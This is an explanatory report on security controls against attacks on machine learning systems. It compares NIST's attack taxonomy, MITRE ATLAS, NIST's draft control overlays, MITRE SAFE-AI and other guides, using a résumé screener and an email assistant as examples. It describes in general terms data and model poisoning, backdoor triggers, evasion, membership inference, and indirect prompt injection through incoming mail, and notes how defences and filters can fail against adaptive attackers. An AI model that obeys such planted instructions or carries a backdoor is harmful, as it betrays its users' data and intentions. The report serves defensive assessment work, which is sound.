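# Security controls against attacks on machine learning, and how far they can be trusted

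## What is adversarial machine learning, and what do "control" and "assurance" mean?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and of defences against them. The subject is about twenty years old. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that researchers found the first attacks on training data in security products, including a system that generated signatures for computer worms in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008. It also counts more than 11,000 preprints on the subject on a single server between 2021 and July 2024.

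Most of the people who have to protect such systems work in information security, an older field in which a system's owner installs controls and an assessor checks them. These terms only partly fit machine learning because of how a model acquires its behaviour.

### Why learning from data opens new routes

A programmer writes the rules of an ordinary program. An attacker looks for a mistake in those rules, and the programmer can correct it. A trained model gets its behaviour from a training algorithm instead of written rules. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until the model's outputs match a collection of examples. The model then handles cases that were not among the examples.

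The developer of a spam filter trains it on messages that users have marked as spam or legitimate, and training picks out the features that go with each label. The developer retrains the filter as users mark more mail, so anyone who can send mail through the service or hold an account on it has some influence over the training data. In a poisoning attack, attackers use this influence to corrupt enough of the training data that the filter misclassifies mail. The attack can succeed without anyone breaking into a server and without any error in the code.

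Suppose a company trains a résumé screener on past applications and the hiring decisions that followed. The model learns patterns that went along with those decisions, rather than a definition of a good candidate. Applicants write the model's input, so if rewording a résumé changes its score while the qualifications stay the same, an applicant can use this to get a wrong result. This is called evasion. The past applications are also personal records, and someone with ordinary access to the model may be able to work out whether a particular person's application was in the training data. This is called membership inference.

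An email assistant runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text and follow instructions. To summarise an inbox, the application passes the owner's request and the messages to the model together as text. Conventional software can use format to separate commands from data, but a language model has no equally firm boundary, so a stranger's message may act as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. It is "indirect" when the text arrives in content the model processes rather than from the user. If the assistant can also send mail or open files, the attack may do much more harm than producing a bad summary.

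AI systems still face the familiar threats. A thief with a stolen password can read the inbox without attacking the model. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that many AI systems are open to both kinds of attack, but they leave attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies.

### How NIST classifies attacks

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks along five dimensions: the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. A description that specifies all five amounts to a threat model.

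NIST divides systems into predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The spam filter and the résumé screener are predictive, and the email assistant is generative. Poisoning takes place during training, while evasion and membership inference take place after deployment. A backdoor usually involves both stages, because the attacker plants a misbehaviour during training and some later input must contain the chosen trigger to activate it.

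For predictive systems, the taxonomy has six capabilities. Four are access to part of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs after deployment, and the source code. The fifth is query access, the ability to submit inputs and receive outputs, as any customer of a cloud service can. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction that applies to attacks in which the attacker supplies training examples but cannot control how they are labelled. Because such attacks exist, careful in-house labelling does not by itself rule out poisoning.

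Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data, the architecture and the settings used in training. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and may have only query access. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions. Researchers still study them because a defence should be tested against the worst case before anyone relies on it. Black-box attacks are more practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

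An attacker's knowledge of a model is distinct from their control over it. Someone who cannot change a model's parameters may still be able to read them, and reading them alone can make an attack stronger. By NIST's definition, an attacker who has the parameters but has not seen the training data is a gray-box attacker, which would include most people who download a published model. Other sources use these terms more loosely, so a test report containing the term "white-box" needs to define it.

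The attacker's goal supplies the main headings of the taxonomy's index, and each heading and each attack has an identifier beginning with NISTAML.

| Class | Identifier | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability violation | NISTAML.01 | Other users lose timely and reliable access | Data poisoning (.013), energy-latency attacks (.014) |
| Integrity violation | NISTAML.02 | Outputs serve the attacker's aim, not the intended one | Evasion (.022), backdoor poisoning (.023) |
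| Privacy compromise | NISTAML.03 | Restricted information leaks | Model extraction (.031), membership inference (.033) |
| Misuse violation | NISTAML.04 | Protections against harmful use fail | Prompt injection (.018) |
| Supply chain attack | NISTAML.05 | A component from a supplier arrives compromised | Model poisoning (.051) |

Some of these headings need explaining. Energy-latency attacks slow a service down by increasing the computation its model needs. "Privacy" is broader than in everyday use and includes secrets about the model itself, which traditional security would class as confidentiality. Misuse is listed only for generative systems. "Supply chain" differs from the other headings because it identifies the attacker's way in without specifying which property fails.

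The index was new in the 2025 edition. Cisco, which employed two of the authors, presents it as a way for other documents to cite an attack precisely. It works well for this, except that prompt injection has the same identifier, .018, under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. A reader who sees only .018 in a control document can't tell which of these the control addresses. Model poisoning, by contrast, has separate identifiers as an availability attack (.011), an integrity attack (.026) and a supply chain attack (.051). On its status page for Vassilev and colleagues, NIST also reports an error on the page where the index begins.

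*Adversarial Machine Learning* is being revised. The draft edition (Hamin et al., 2026) keeps the hierarchy of stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge, and comments are due by 18 December 2026. NIST's announcement (2026) describes a focus on attacks against agentic systems, in which a model takes actions such as browsing the web or running commands, and a separate index for those attacks. The agency now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the 2025 edition had "AI". While the draft is open for comment, the March 2025 identifiers remain the ones to cite.

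### MITRE ATLAS

Defenders use ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, to understand how an incident unfolds, which a classification by type does little to show. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, maintains this public catalogue. According to MITRE (2023), it draws on real attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system to test it. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older and widely used catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems.

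ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one step of an incident, such as initial access or exfiltration (getting data out). A technique is a way to achieve that goal, for example by poisoning training data. A mitigation is a security concept or a class of technology that can keep an attack from succeeding. A case study records a particular attack, such as one on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that led to losses of more than $77 million.

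Most ATLAS tactics resemble those in ATT&CK, but CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains that two exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access covers how close the attacker gets to the model, from a public query interface to possession of the parameters. AI Attack Staging covers the preparation specific to attacks on machine learning. Because AI Model Access is a tactic, ATLAS treats white-box or black-box access as something an attacker gains during an incident, not as a fixed trait of the attacker.

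Version 2026.05 of the MITRE ATLAS data file, dated 27 May 2026, lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). Some sources give 170 techniques for the same release; CyberDefenders reaches about 170 by including sub-techniques. EC-Council, a certification body, gives 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. For September 2025, MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. In about eight months, the combined number of techniques and sub-techniques grew by roughly half and the number of mitigations by about a third.

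Much of the new material concerns language models and agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with banks, security firms and other companies helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS. MITRE has also moved to monthly releases, so anyone who ties controls to ATLAS entries should record the version.

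A technique's inclusion in ATLAS doesn't prove that criminals use it. Since September 2025, MITRE has graded the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means only that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and "Demonstrated" is a further grade. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that lets users sort techniques by these maturity grades. Mitigations also need careful reading, because MITRE defines them as things that *can* prevent a successful attack. How often they do so in a given system is a separate question, which controls and assurance address.

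### Controls, baselines and residual risk

A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that a system owner puts in place and an assessor can check. Examples are a rule that two people must approve each new source of training data and a cap on the number of queries per customer. "Make the model robust" is not a control, because it gives an assessor nothing specific to check. An ATLAS mitigation may be only a broad concept, which someone must then turn into one or more controls.

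Most system owners start with a baseline, a standard set of controls for a level of risk. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* has three security baselines, for systems where a failure would have low, moderate or high impact, plus a privacy baseline that applies at every level. The owner then tailors the baseline to the system. When many owners need the same adjustments, they can use an overlay, which customises a baseline for a whole community, technology or operating environment. NIST has a project to write overlays for AI, and MITRE's SAFE-AI framework links AI threats to controls.

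An overlay might be worth the effort for a system like the email assistant. A baseline designed for general information systems would cover the assistant's passwords, logs and backups, but an owner could carry out every item and still have done nothing specific about a stranger's message that the assistant treats as an instruction.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Vassilev and colleagues assess risk by how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. They decline to recommend an acceptable level because it depends on the application. Someone in the organisation has to decide what level is acceptable, and can do so sensibly only with some idea of how well the controls perform.

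### Assurance, and three claims about one control

NIST's glossary defines assurance in several ways. The most useful definition, adapted from an international standard, is "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim about security or privacy, whether the claim concerns the present or the future. Under this definition, assurance applies to a particular claim, not to a product as a whole, so evidence that supports one claim about a control may be worthless for another.

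Suppose the owner of the email assistant installs a filter that screens incoming messages for planted instructions. In conversation, and sometimes in documents, people tend to confuse three statements about the filter.

*The control is present.* The filter is switched on, and all incoming mail passes through it. An assessor can verify this by inspecting the configuration and records.

*The control works as built.* The filter catches the kinds of message its designers meant it to catch, at the rate they specified. To check this, the assessor needs a test of the installed version on a suitable set of messages.

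*The control stops the attack.* An attacker who wants private mail from the inbox does not get it. This is a much larger claim because the attacker can choose any message, including kinds the designers never thought of, and may know how the filter behaves. Only testers with the same freedom can produce evidence about this claim, and defences that scored well on fixed tests have failed when tested this way.

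Security assessors know some form of this distinction. In US federal practice, they check whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and meet the organisation's requirements. One of NIST's older definitions of assurance also separates correct functioning from resistance to deliberate penetration or bypass. But the result of an assessment depends heavily on how the requirement is worded. If the requirement is "screen incoming messages for instructions", the filter meets it even when an attacker gets through.

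In some parts of security, mathematical proofs can show that a control that works as built will also stop an attack. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of cryptography, where designers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions. They write that the widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that researchers have begun to publish impossibility results showing limits on what common mitigations can achieve. Practitioners therefore adopt most mitigations because they appear to work, and a new attack technique can defeat one even if nothing in the system has changed. For example, a message filter could still be running and catching every message in the old test set, so an assessor who repeated last year's checks would find nothing wrong.

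## How is a threat turned into a list of security controls?

An assessor can learn from NIST's taxonomy that an applicant may try to mislead a résumé screener, corrupt its training data or find out who applied before. The assessor can do little with this knowledge until someone translates the threats into controls. A mapping is a published table or text that links named threats to named controls. Two public mappings draw on SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of controls. NIST has been preparing one of them since 2025 as a series of overlays, and MITRE published the other, SAFE-AI, in April 2025.

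SP 800-53 groups its controls into families, each with a two-letter code. AC stands for access control, CM for configuration management, RA for risk assessment, and SI for system and information integrity. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which adds to a base control. For example, SA-11 requires developers to test what they build, and SA-11(02) adds threat modelling and vulnerability analyses. Many controls contain blanks, called organization-defined parameters, for details such as how often to run a scan.

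NIST wrote the catalogue for information systems of every kind. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* supports reusing it for AI because the security of an AI system is closely tied to that of the infrastructure underneath, and because many organisations already have people and procedures for installing and assessing these controls. A slide deck from May, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), adds that the controls for AI "will largely be similar" to those for any other software. This is plainly right for a stolen password but less obvious for an applicant who rewords a résumé. Mapping threats to controls is a good way to find out how well the catalogue covers attacks on AI.

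### How NIST builds an overlay

NIST (2026) set out its three-step method in an annotated outline, a partly written draft for a workshop on 14 January 2026.

The drafters match the attacks and mitigations in the 2025 edition of the taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53. Each worked entry ends with the NISTAML identifiers of the relevant attacks, so a reader can trace a control back to the threats it addresses.

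Next they identify the controls that the organisation presumably already has. NIST assumes that the owner has rated the system as moderate impact and has implemented the entire moderate baseline, on top of an organisation-wide security programme. The overlay can then concentrate on what AI adds. An owner who hasn't done this earlier work gets the additions without the controls they build on. NIST intends to revisit the assumption and asked the workshop for alternatives.

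Finally, the drafters tailor the controls to each of the outline's two use cases. In one, a company analyses proprietary sensor data to predict equipment failures and order repairs automatically. In the other, a company scans résumés from the public, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the first round of screening. Both cases cover models on the company's premises and models in a supplier's cloud.

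Baseline controls stay in the overlay after the second step. Five of the eleven controls that the outline covers in full are already in the moderate baseline. NIST lists them again because a control such as least privilege needs new guidance when the "users" include training pipelines. An overlay may also contain an enhancement without its base control, on the assumption that the base control is already running somewhere in the underlying IT system.

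By May the order had changed. The NIST slides start with the use case, followed by a risk assessment, the tailoring of controls, and a search for gaps between existing controls and the identified risks. This order seems better because an owner who starts from the system can ask what an attacker would want from it, and the search for gaps leaves a place to record risks that no control covers. The slides also drop the moderate baseline and now assume only that the organisation has chosen and implemented controls for its ordinary IT risks. The risk assessment for predictive AI is "notional", so an owner with a real system still has to do one.

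### What one entry contains

Each entry starts with the control's identifier and name, followed by a yes or no for whether it is in the moderate baseline. The next field gives the phases of the AI life cycle when the control applies, which can be training, deployment, maintenance, or "continuous" for controls that never stop. The entry then lists assumptions, often including that an existing company-wide process can do part of the job.

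The tailoring field holds most of the text. In it, NIST can suggest values for the blanks, change the control's wording, rewrite the accompanying discussion, or point to related controls and references. The last field lists the relevant attack identifiers.

The drafters wrote new discussion for all eleven worked entries, but they filled in a blank only once, for vulnerability scanning, and never changed the wording of a requirement. In SP 800-53, the control statement contains the requirement and the discussion explains it. An owner could therefore meet four of the five baseline controls as written, all except vulnerability scanning, by doing what the baseline already required. The six controls from outside the baseline add requirements, but in the catalogue's general wording. Someone who reads the discussion will know to check training pipelines and model files, but an assessor would have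 a weak basis for failing a system whose owner had not checked them.

The entry has no field for evidence. An identifier in the last line means that NIST considers the control relevant to an attack, but does not show how often the control stops that attack or under what conditions.

### The résumé screener, control by control

In NIST's hiring case, the company updates the model after interviews and hires. This changes the threat considerably because a stranger's text reaches the model twice, first as an input to score and later, after the company decides, as a training example.

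The table shows six of the eleven worked entries. Targeted poisoning (.024) makes a model get chosen cases wrong, data reconstruction (.032) recovers training records, and property inference (.034) reveals facts about the training set as a whole.

| Control | In moderate baseline? | Phase | Attack identifiers (NISTAML) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Yes | Continuous | .011 and .013: model poisoning and data poisoning, as availability attacks |
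| CM-04, Impact Analyses | Yes | Continuous | .022: evasion |
| RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Continuous | .024 and .026: targeted poisoning, and model poisoning as an integrity attack |
| SA-11(02), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | No | Training, deployment | .013, .022, .05 and .051: data poisoning, evasion, supply chain attacks in general, and model poisoning through a supplier |
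| SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Deployment, maintenance | .03 and .031 to .034: privacy attacks in general, model extraction, data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference |
| SI-04(02), Automated Tools and Mechanisms for Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Continuous | .031: model extraction |

The entries cover predictive AI in general and don't mention résumés or machinery, although the outline's method is supposed to include tailoring for each use case. The applications to hiring below are illustrations.

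**AC-06** limits every person and program to the access they need. NIST extends this to non-human identities and suggests separate accounts for the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the software that monitors it. In the hiring system, the scoring service could then read the model but not overwrite it, and the retraining pipeline could open the hiring records but not the payroll. This limits what a thief can poison with one stolen service account. It doesn't stop an applicant from poisoning the data, because an applicant needs no account to get a résumé into next year's training set. Applicants are at least subject to the "label limit" in NIST's taxonomy, since they choose the text but the company decides whether the example counts as a successful hire.

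**CM-04** requires an analysis before a change goes live. NIST includes it because a minor configuration change can significantly alter a model's behaviour, so the analysis should cover machine learning libraries and the data pipeline as well as servers. For example, if the company replaced the component that turns uploaded files into plain text, someone would first check whether the new component changes any scores. The entry's only attack identifier is evasion, which is odd, because an applicant can evade a model that nobody has changed.

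**RA-05** covers scanning for known vulnerabilities. Here NIST fills in the frequency that the control leaves blank, calling for scans at deployment, after any significant change to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets according to risk. The discussion adds machine learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, and model artifacts (files such as the trained parameters). Scanning can find a flawed library through which an intruder might replace the screener's parameters. An ordinary scanner may not notice anything wrong with the replaced parameters themselves, since they are numbers and have no published list of flaws.

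Under **SA-11(02)**, developers keep their threat model up to date from development to deployment and track weaknesses in the model, the data sets and the tools. The screener's threat model should identify applicants as possible attackers, since they are outsiders who write the input, can apply more than once, and supply text that is later used for training. NIST assumes that the same methods of analysis apply whether the company develops the model or buys it. A buyer usually can't do the analysis alone and would have to get it from the vendor.

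**SC-07(10)** has the widest reach of the six, covering the whole privacy class and four particular attacks. In ordinary IT, a tool that prevents exfiltration monitors the network's edge for files being sent out. A membership inference attack doesn't require any file to leave, because the attacker uses answers that the service is supposed to give. NIST's assumptions for this entry extend the protection to information that escapes through use of the application. The discussion also calls for tests, with a frequency that may depend on how sensitive the data are and how critical the system is. The risk depends largely on what the screener returns, since an applicant who sees only "invited" or "rejected" learns far less than one who sees a score to three decimal places.

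**SI-04(02)** provides automated monitoring in real time. NIST says the tools track all interactions with the data sets, the algorithms and the deployed model, detect attempts at poisoning and evasion, and flag possible attempts to extract information about the model. Staff get alerts according to severity. At the screener, a burst of near-identical applications might trigger an alert. NIST doesn't specify how to distinguish an evasive résumé from a well-written one.

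### Gaps and odd matches in the draft

Evasion appears under four of the eleven worked controls: impact analysis, threat modelling, SA-15(01) on quality metrics, and SA-15(08) on reusing information about threats and vulnerabilities from earlier systems. All four concern what developers know, measure and record, and none of their entries gives a method of making a model robust.

The entry on quality metrics deals most directly with the model itself. NIST suggests that the metrics may include benchmarks for resilience against known attack types, and expects a model to meet them before it goes into use. A company could set a demanding benchmark, for example that a screener's ranking stay stable when an independent tester rewords a set of résumés. But the company chooses both the benchmark and the pass mark, so a weak benchmark would also satisfy the entry. The entry also contains no technique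 for improving a model that fails.

The identifiers don't always match the text above them. The discussion of SI-04(02) mentions poisoning and evasion, but its only identifier is .031, which stands for model extraction. SC-05(03), a control for detecting denial of service, also has .031. Its discussion mentions "uncontrolled queries", which could refer to extraction, but its stated purposes also include keeping the model from overloading itself through uncontrolled updates. No worked entry uses .014, the taxonomy's identifier for attacks that exhaust a model's computing power.

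These slips matter more than they would in a document that people read from start to finish. NIST plans to publish the finished overlays in several data formats through its online reference tool, and an owner using a spreadsheet or a compliance program will filter them by identifier. Someone who filtered the current draft for evasion would miss the monitoring control, even though its discussion mentions evasion.

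NIST presents the draft as incomplete. It describes the worked entries as illustrations of the level of detail it intends, and lists 48 more controls and enhancements as candidates. Many would fill obvious gaps: validating inputs (SI-10), filtering outputs (SI-15), penetration testing (CA-08), recording where components and data come from (SR-04), and differential privacy (SI-19(06)), a mathematical technique that limits what anyone can learn about a single record. The candidates have no attack identifiers or tailoring yet, so it is not known which ones NIST will assign to evasion.

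Some controls will need a lot of tailoring. SI-10(05) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. That suits the maintenance model, because the company owns its sensors. A hiring system has to accept applications from people the company doesn't know, so the company can require a file format but can hardly restrict the sources. NIST also invited proposals for controls that SP 800-53 lacks, which could include one that acts directly on a model's behaviour.

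### The planned volumes and the missing draft

NIST plans a general volume on method, NISTIR 8605, and four volumes of controls. It retitled all four between January and May 2026.

| Volume | Subject in January 2026 | Title in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Controls for Securing Predictive AI Systems |
| 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Controls for Securing Generative AI Systems |
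| 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | Controls for Developing Secure AI Systems |
| 8605D | Using agentic AI, with one agent or several | Controls for Securing Agentic AI Systems |

NIST expects organisations to combine the overlays. The email assistant from the previous section would need 8605B because it runs on a language model, and also 8605D if it can send messages on its own. Work on agents has drawn the most outside interest so far. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that tests AI systems, received more than 500 responses to a request for information on agent security, and NIST will use them for the agent overlay.

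The drafts of NIST 8605 and 8605A are behind schedule. As of January, NIST planned to release them for public comment by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. In May, Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, expected the predictive draft in the summer and the agentic draft by early autumn, with final versions by 2027.

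On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that an executive order of 29 September requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Earlier documents keep their wording. The project page was last updated on the day of the renaming and still offers only the January outline for download. No public draft of 8605 or 8605A seems to have appeared by early December.

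The outline cites the taxonomy's 2025 identifiers throughout. If the new edition that Hamin and four co-authors have drafted renumbers any of them, NIST and anyone who has built a compliance tool on the outline will have to revise the last field of every affected entry.

### SAFE-AI's grid of threats and system elements

Assessors who need a finished document can use MITRE's *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), which takes its threats largely from ATLAS. It is for people who plan and carry out security assessments, mainly of US federal systems. The team wrote it because NIST had not yet published guidance on securing AI systems, and they feared that assessors trained on conventional IT would overlook threats specific to AI. The framework fits into three of the seven steps of NIST's Risk Management Framework, the standard federal procedure: preparing, selecting controls and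 assessing them.

Its core is a grid with 40 threats down the side and four "system elements" across the top:

- The **environment** is the setting in which the system operates, with its infrastructure, network, computing power and storage.
- The **AI platform** is the software around the model, including the application and the operating system.
- The **AI model** is the program and algorithms that turn input into output.
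- The **AI data** are the data used for training and tuning.

Every risk must be addressed under at least one of the four elements. Kressel and colleagues use a table with a row for each threat and a column for each element, and list the SP 800-53 controls that apply in each cell. Each row also has a paragraph on the concern, a related ATLAS identifier and a note on residual risk. The same control can appear in several columns because an assessor would ask about it differently in each. An appendix supplies interview questions for assessors to use.

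The grid covers more than adversarial machine learning. Some rows describe attacks on models, but others cover missing software patches, inadequate backups, power supply and bias. A few reflect a particular client's system. The row on evasion refers to forms arriving from the IRS, the US tax authority, without a gatekeeper, and another row names Google's document-reading service. The owner of a different system has to work out the equivalents.

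The grid draws on 100 controls and enhancements. According to the markings in the document's list, 78 are in the moderate baseline, seven are only in the high baseline, and 15 are in no baseline. An organisation that meets NIST's assumption about the moderate baseline therefore nominally has more than three quarters of the SAFE-AI controls already. For those, the new work is checking that each control actually covers the model and its data. The other 22 include penetration testing, data sanitisation and provenance, and a moderate-impact system may have none of these.

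### Two kinds of poisoning, one control or six

The rows for data poisoning and model poisoning are worth setting side by side, because the attacks overlap and the controls hardly do.

| System element | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | SC-07, Boundary Protection; SC-08, Transmission Confidentiality and Integrity | None |
| AI platform | None | None |
| AI model | SC-08 | SR-03, Supply Chain Controls and Processes |
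| AI data | AC-14, Permitted Actions Without Identification or Authentication; CM-07, Least Functionality; SC-08; SI-04, System Monitoring; SI-10, Information Input Validation | None |

Kressel and colleagues assign six controls against data poisoning. The controls protect data in transit, limit what anyone can do without logging in, and check and monitor the data itself. They suit the résumé screener better than NIST's AC-06 entry does, because AC-14 requires the owner to decide what an unidentified member of the public may do, and SI-10 (input validation) applies to the résumé whoever sends it. In conventional software, though, input validation mostly means checking format, length and permitted characters. A résumé written to skew the model could pass these checks, so SI-10 helps against poisoning only if the owner adds tests designed for training data.

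Model poisoning gets a single control, SR-03, which governs the supply chain. That control suits models that arrive from a supplier already compromised, but the row's description is much wider and includes changes to code, parameters, training objectives and training data. Kressel and colleagues list control of access to models and data, continual testing, and baselines for data and performance as mitigations, yet the row includes none of the catalogue's access controls. Both rows also cite the same ATLAS technique, Poison Training Data, which suggests that the distinction between them was never clear.

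The missing controls are elsewhere in the grid. The "loss of models" row, which includes malicious corruption of a model, has nine controls in the model column alone, including access enforcement, separation of duties and restrictions on who may make changes. The row on backdoors and malware has 17 different controls across the four elements. An owner worried about a tampered model could therefore find one control or 17, depending on which row seemed to fit. Kressel and colleagues do refer readers of the poisoning row to the insider threats row for more controls, so the grid works better for readers who follow the cross-references than for those who look up a single row.

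SAFE-AI and the NIST outline have much the same gap in their controls against evasion. SAFE-AI lists three controls, all for the platform: monitoring accounts for atypical use, detecting unsanctioned information as it passes between security domains, and validating input. Its model column is empty, as it is for direct and indirect prompt injection. In each of these attacks, someone supplies an input that the model handles wrongly, and the controls offered restrict who can reach the model, inspect what they send or monitor what happens. These controls may be worth having, but an owner who wants the model itself to handle a hostile input correctly will have to look outside both mappings, and probably outside SP 800-53.

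### Hybrid controls

The model often belongs to a supplier rather than to the screener's owner, and NIST's hiring case allows for this by including third-party cloud models. The list of controls then needs another column for who carries out each control.

In US federal practice, a common control is one that an organisation provides centrally, such as a company-wide login service, and that individual systems inherit. Kressel and colleagues advise against treating a cloud AI service in the same way and inheriting every control from the provider. They write that the controls on AI services are typically hybrid, meaning that the system using the service must implement all or part of each control and may inherit only the rest. When allocating and documenting controls, the team has to establish exactly how responsibility for each one is divided between the service's consumer and its producer.

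Suppose a supplier hosts the résumé model and an employer sends it applications. Under AC-06, the supplier restricts which of its engineers can alter the parameters, and the employer restricts which of its staff can change the cut-off score or approve records for retraining. RA-05 is fairly easy to divide, since each side can scan its own software. SI-04(02) is harder to divide, because neither side has the full record that NIST's entry seems to call for unless they agree to exchange some of their data. The supplier sees every query, possibly from many customers, and is better placed to notice an attempt to copy the model. The employer knows which applications came from the same person and what happened to those applications afterwards.

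Kressel and colleagues argue that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume that the model now contains that information and protect it accordingly, because someone may be able to extract the information through queries. A supplier that retrains the screener on an employer's hiring records therefore holds those records, in effect, in a second form. If the employer's contract requires the applications to be deleted after a year, someone must also decide whether to delete the parameters trained on them, and which party will show the assessor that this has been done.

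## Do the published guides agree, and what do they leave out?

NIST's overlays and SAFE-AI both draw on SP 800-53, and neither offers much to make a model itself resist hostile inputs. Other guides start from machine learning and recommend changes to the model. They largely agree on what to do about evasion and poisoned training data, but they give little guidance on which measures to choose when an owner can't implement them all.

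### The guides and their layout

The July release of MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2026) has more than 35 mitigations, many of which MITRE rewrote that month. Each has a description, a list of the life-cycle phases in which it applies, and at least one category: policy, ordinary technical security, or technical measures specific to AI.

*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2024), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes 28 risks and 19 countermeasures and links them in a cross-reference table. The guide so far covers only language models.

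Two formal standards came out in 2026. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published EN 304 223 on 15 January. According to a trade-press report, IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026), it has 13 principles across five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. ISO/IEC 27090 followed on 14 October, and ISO/IEC (2026) intend it for organisations of every type and size that develop or use AI. According to a specialist firm's description, IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page of advice on each.

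NIST's Cyber AI Profile is less far along. NIST released a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025. It took comments until 30 January 2026 and held further working sessions in May. The Profile applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The Framework groups the results a security programme should achieve under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Only one of the Profile's three focus areas deals with securing AI systems. The other two cover using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use it.

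The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide that volunteers maintain under the OWASP Foundation, a non-profit for software security. It groups its controls by threat.

### Evasion

MITRE recommends several measures against misleading inputs such as a reworded résumé. Hardening includes adversarial training, in which developers train the model on manipulated inputs so that it learns to handle them. An ensemble combines different models so that misleading one of them isn't enough to decide the result. Input restoration alters each input before the model processes it, to try to disrupt the attacker's changes. A detector is meant to block manipulated inputs. MITRE also suggests combining independent sensors, which suits a car with cameras and radar but has no obvious use in hiring.

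Defenders can also make it harder for an attacker to find an input that works by withholding information such as confidence scores and by limiting how many queries each user can make.

Alt and colleagues also suggest adversarial training and limits on queries. For text, they add checks for spelling errors, hidden characters and lookalike characters. They mention models with a certificate of robustness, but only for "special cases". Such a certificate guarantees that sufficiently small changes to an input leave the output unchanged. MITRE lists certified methods next to adversarial training and an older technique called defensive distillation, but doesn't say that only the certified methods come with a mathematical guarantee. The OWASP AI Exchange also includes adversarial training.

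The formal standards are harder to compare on this point. ISO/IEC 27090 includes evasion among its threats, but IsecT describes it as misleading an algorithm with crafted "training or prompt inputs". NIST would call the use of crafted training inputs poisoning. IDM's account of the ETSI standard names data poisoning, model obfuscation and indirect prompt injection, but not evasion. The Cyber AI Profile starts from the results an organisation wants, so its users have to work out which ones apply to a reworded résumé.

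Some of MITRE's advice has become more careful. In an older machine-readable copy, its only advice on query limits was to limit the number and rate of queries. The July text adds that limits may not help against attacks that need few requests, or against attackers who work on a model offline. For example, limits might not stop an applicant who needs only one good rewording. MITRE also used to describe input restoration as nullifying or reversing an attacker's changes. It now describes it as removing, reducing or disrupting them, and tells owners to test the method against attackers who take it into account. These additions are more useful than another listed measure would be, because they help an owner see when a measure is likely to fail.

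### Poisoned training data

The guides agree even more on poisoning. MITRE recommends restricting access to training data, keeping a history of each data set's source and changes, and removing poisoned examples before training. A model that keeps learning, such as a screener that the company updates after each round of hiring, needs this cleaning repeatedly. MITRE also recommends testing the finished model for backdoors and watching for drift in its behaviour or data.

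Alt and colleagues focus more on how developers choose data sources. They advise developers to judge the credibility of each source, prefer cryptographically signed collections, and use many sources of different origin so that no single attacker has much influence. They also advise recording which data went into which version of the model. For data from the public web, they suggest collecting at varying intervals, so that a brief manipulation of a website is less likely to end up in the training set.

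Each of these measures covers less than its name suggests. A signature shows that nobody has changed a collection since it was signed, but any poison added before then remains. A record of sources would help the hiring company trace a bad example to an application, but only after someone had become suspicious. MITRE's entry on cleaning begins with the instruction to "detect and remove or remediate poisoned training data", without a method for recognising such data. Its most concrete suggestion is a content policy against material such as offensive language, which a poisoned résumé need not contain.

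Testing has a similar weakness. Alt and colleagues warn that a planted behaviour may appear only at a certain time or in a certain setting, which makes it hard to find. MITRE's entry on validating models recommends testing for backdoor triggers but doesn't give this warning.

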